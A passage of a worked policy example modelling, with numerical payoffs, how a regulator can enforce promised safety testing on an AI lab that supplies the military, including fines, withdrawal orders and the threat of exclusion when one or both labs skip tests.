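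Now suppose the same lab never refused anything, but released an update without the tests it had promised. Skipping them saved it 8, but the inspectors have a nine-in-ten chance of noticing and the fine is 12, so the expected fine of 10.8 is more than the lab saved. The regulator orders the lab to withdraw the update and run the tests. The army goes back to the previous version and loses 4 for a few weeks, while the public avoids a risk worth 20. If one military system can't do without the update, the defence secretary can sign an exemption for that system alone, and the public version stays offline.

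If the lab ignores the order, the regulator can exclude it, because exclusion is worth 20 and the army would lose 15. When S was 35, a threat to exclude the lab would not have been credible, because S was greater than 20.

The combination works less well if both labs skipped their tests. Excluding both would leave the army with a third supplier whose model is worth 70 and costs 15 to adopt. The army would lose 45, so the regulator would face its original problem again. Both labs could easily have skipped tests, since labs copy one another's shortcuts, and in June 2026 experts said that other leading models had the same weakness as Anthropic's. The regulator could still fine both labs and make them repair their models one at a time, so that the army always had one running.
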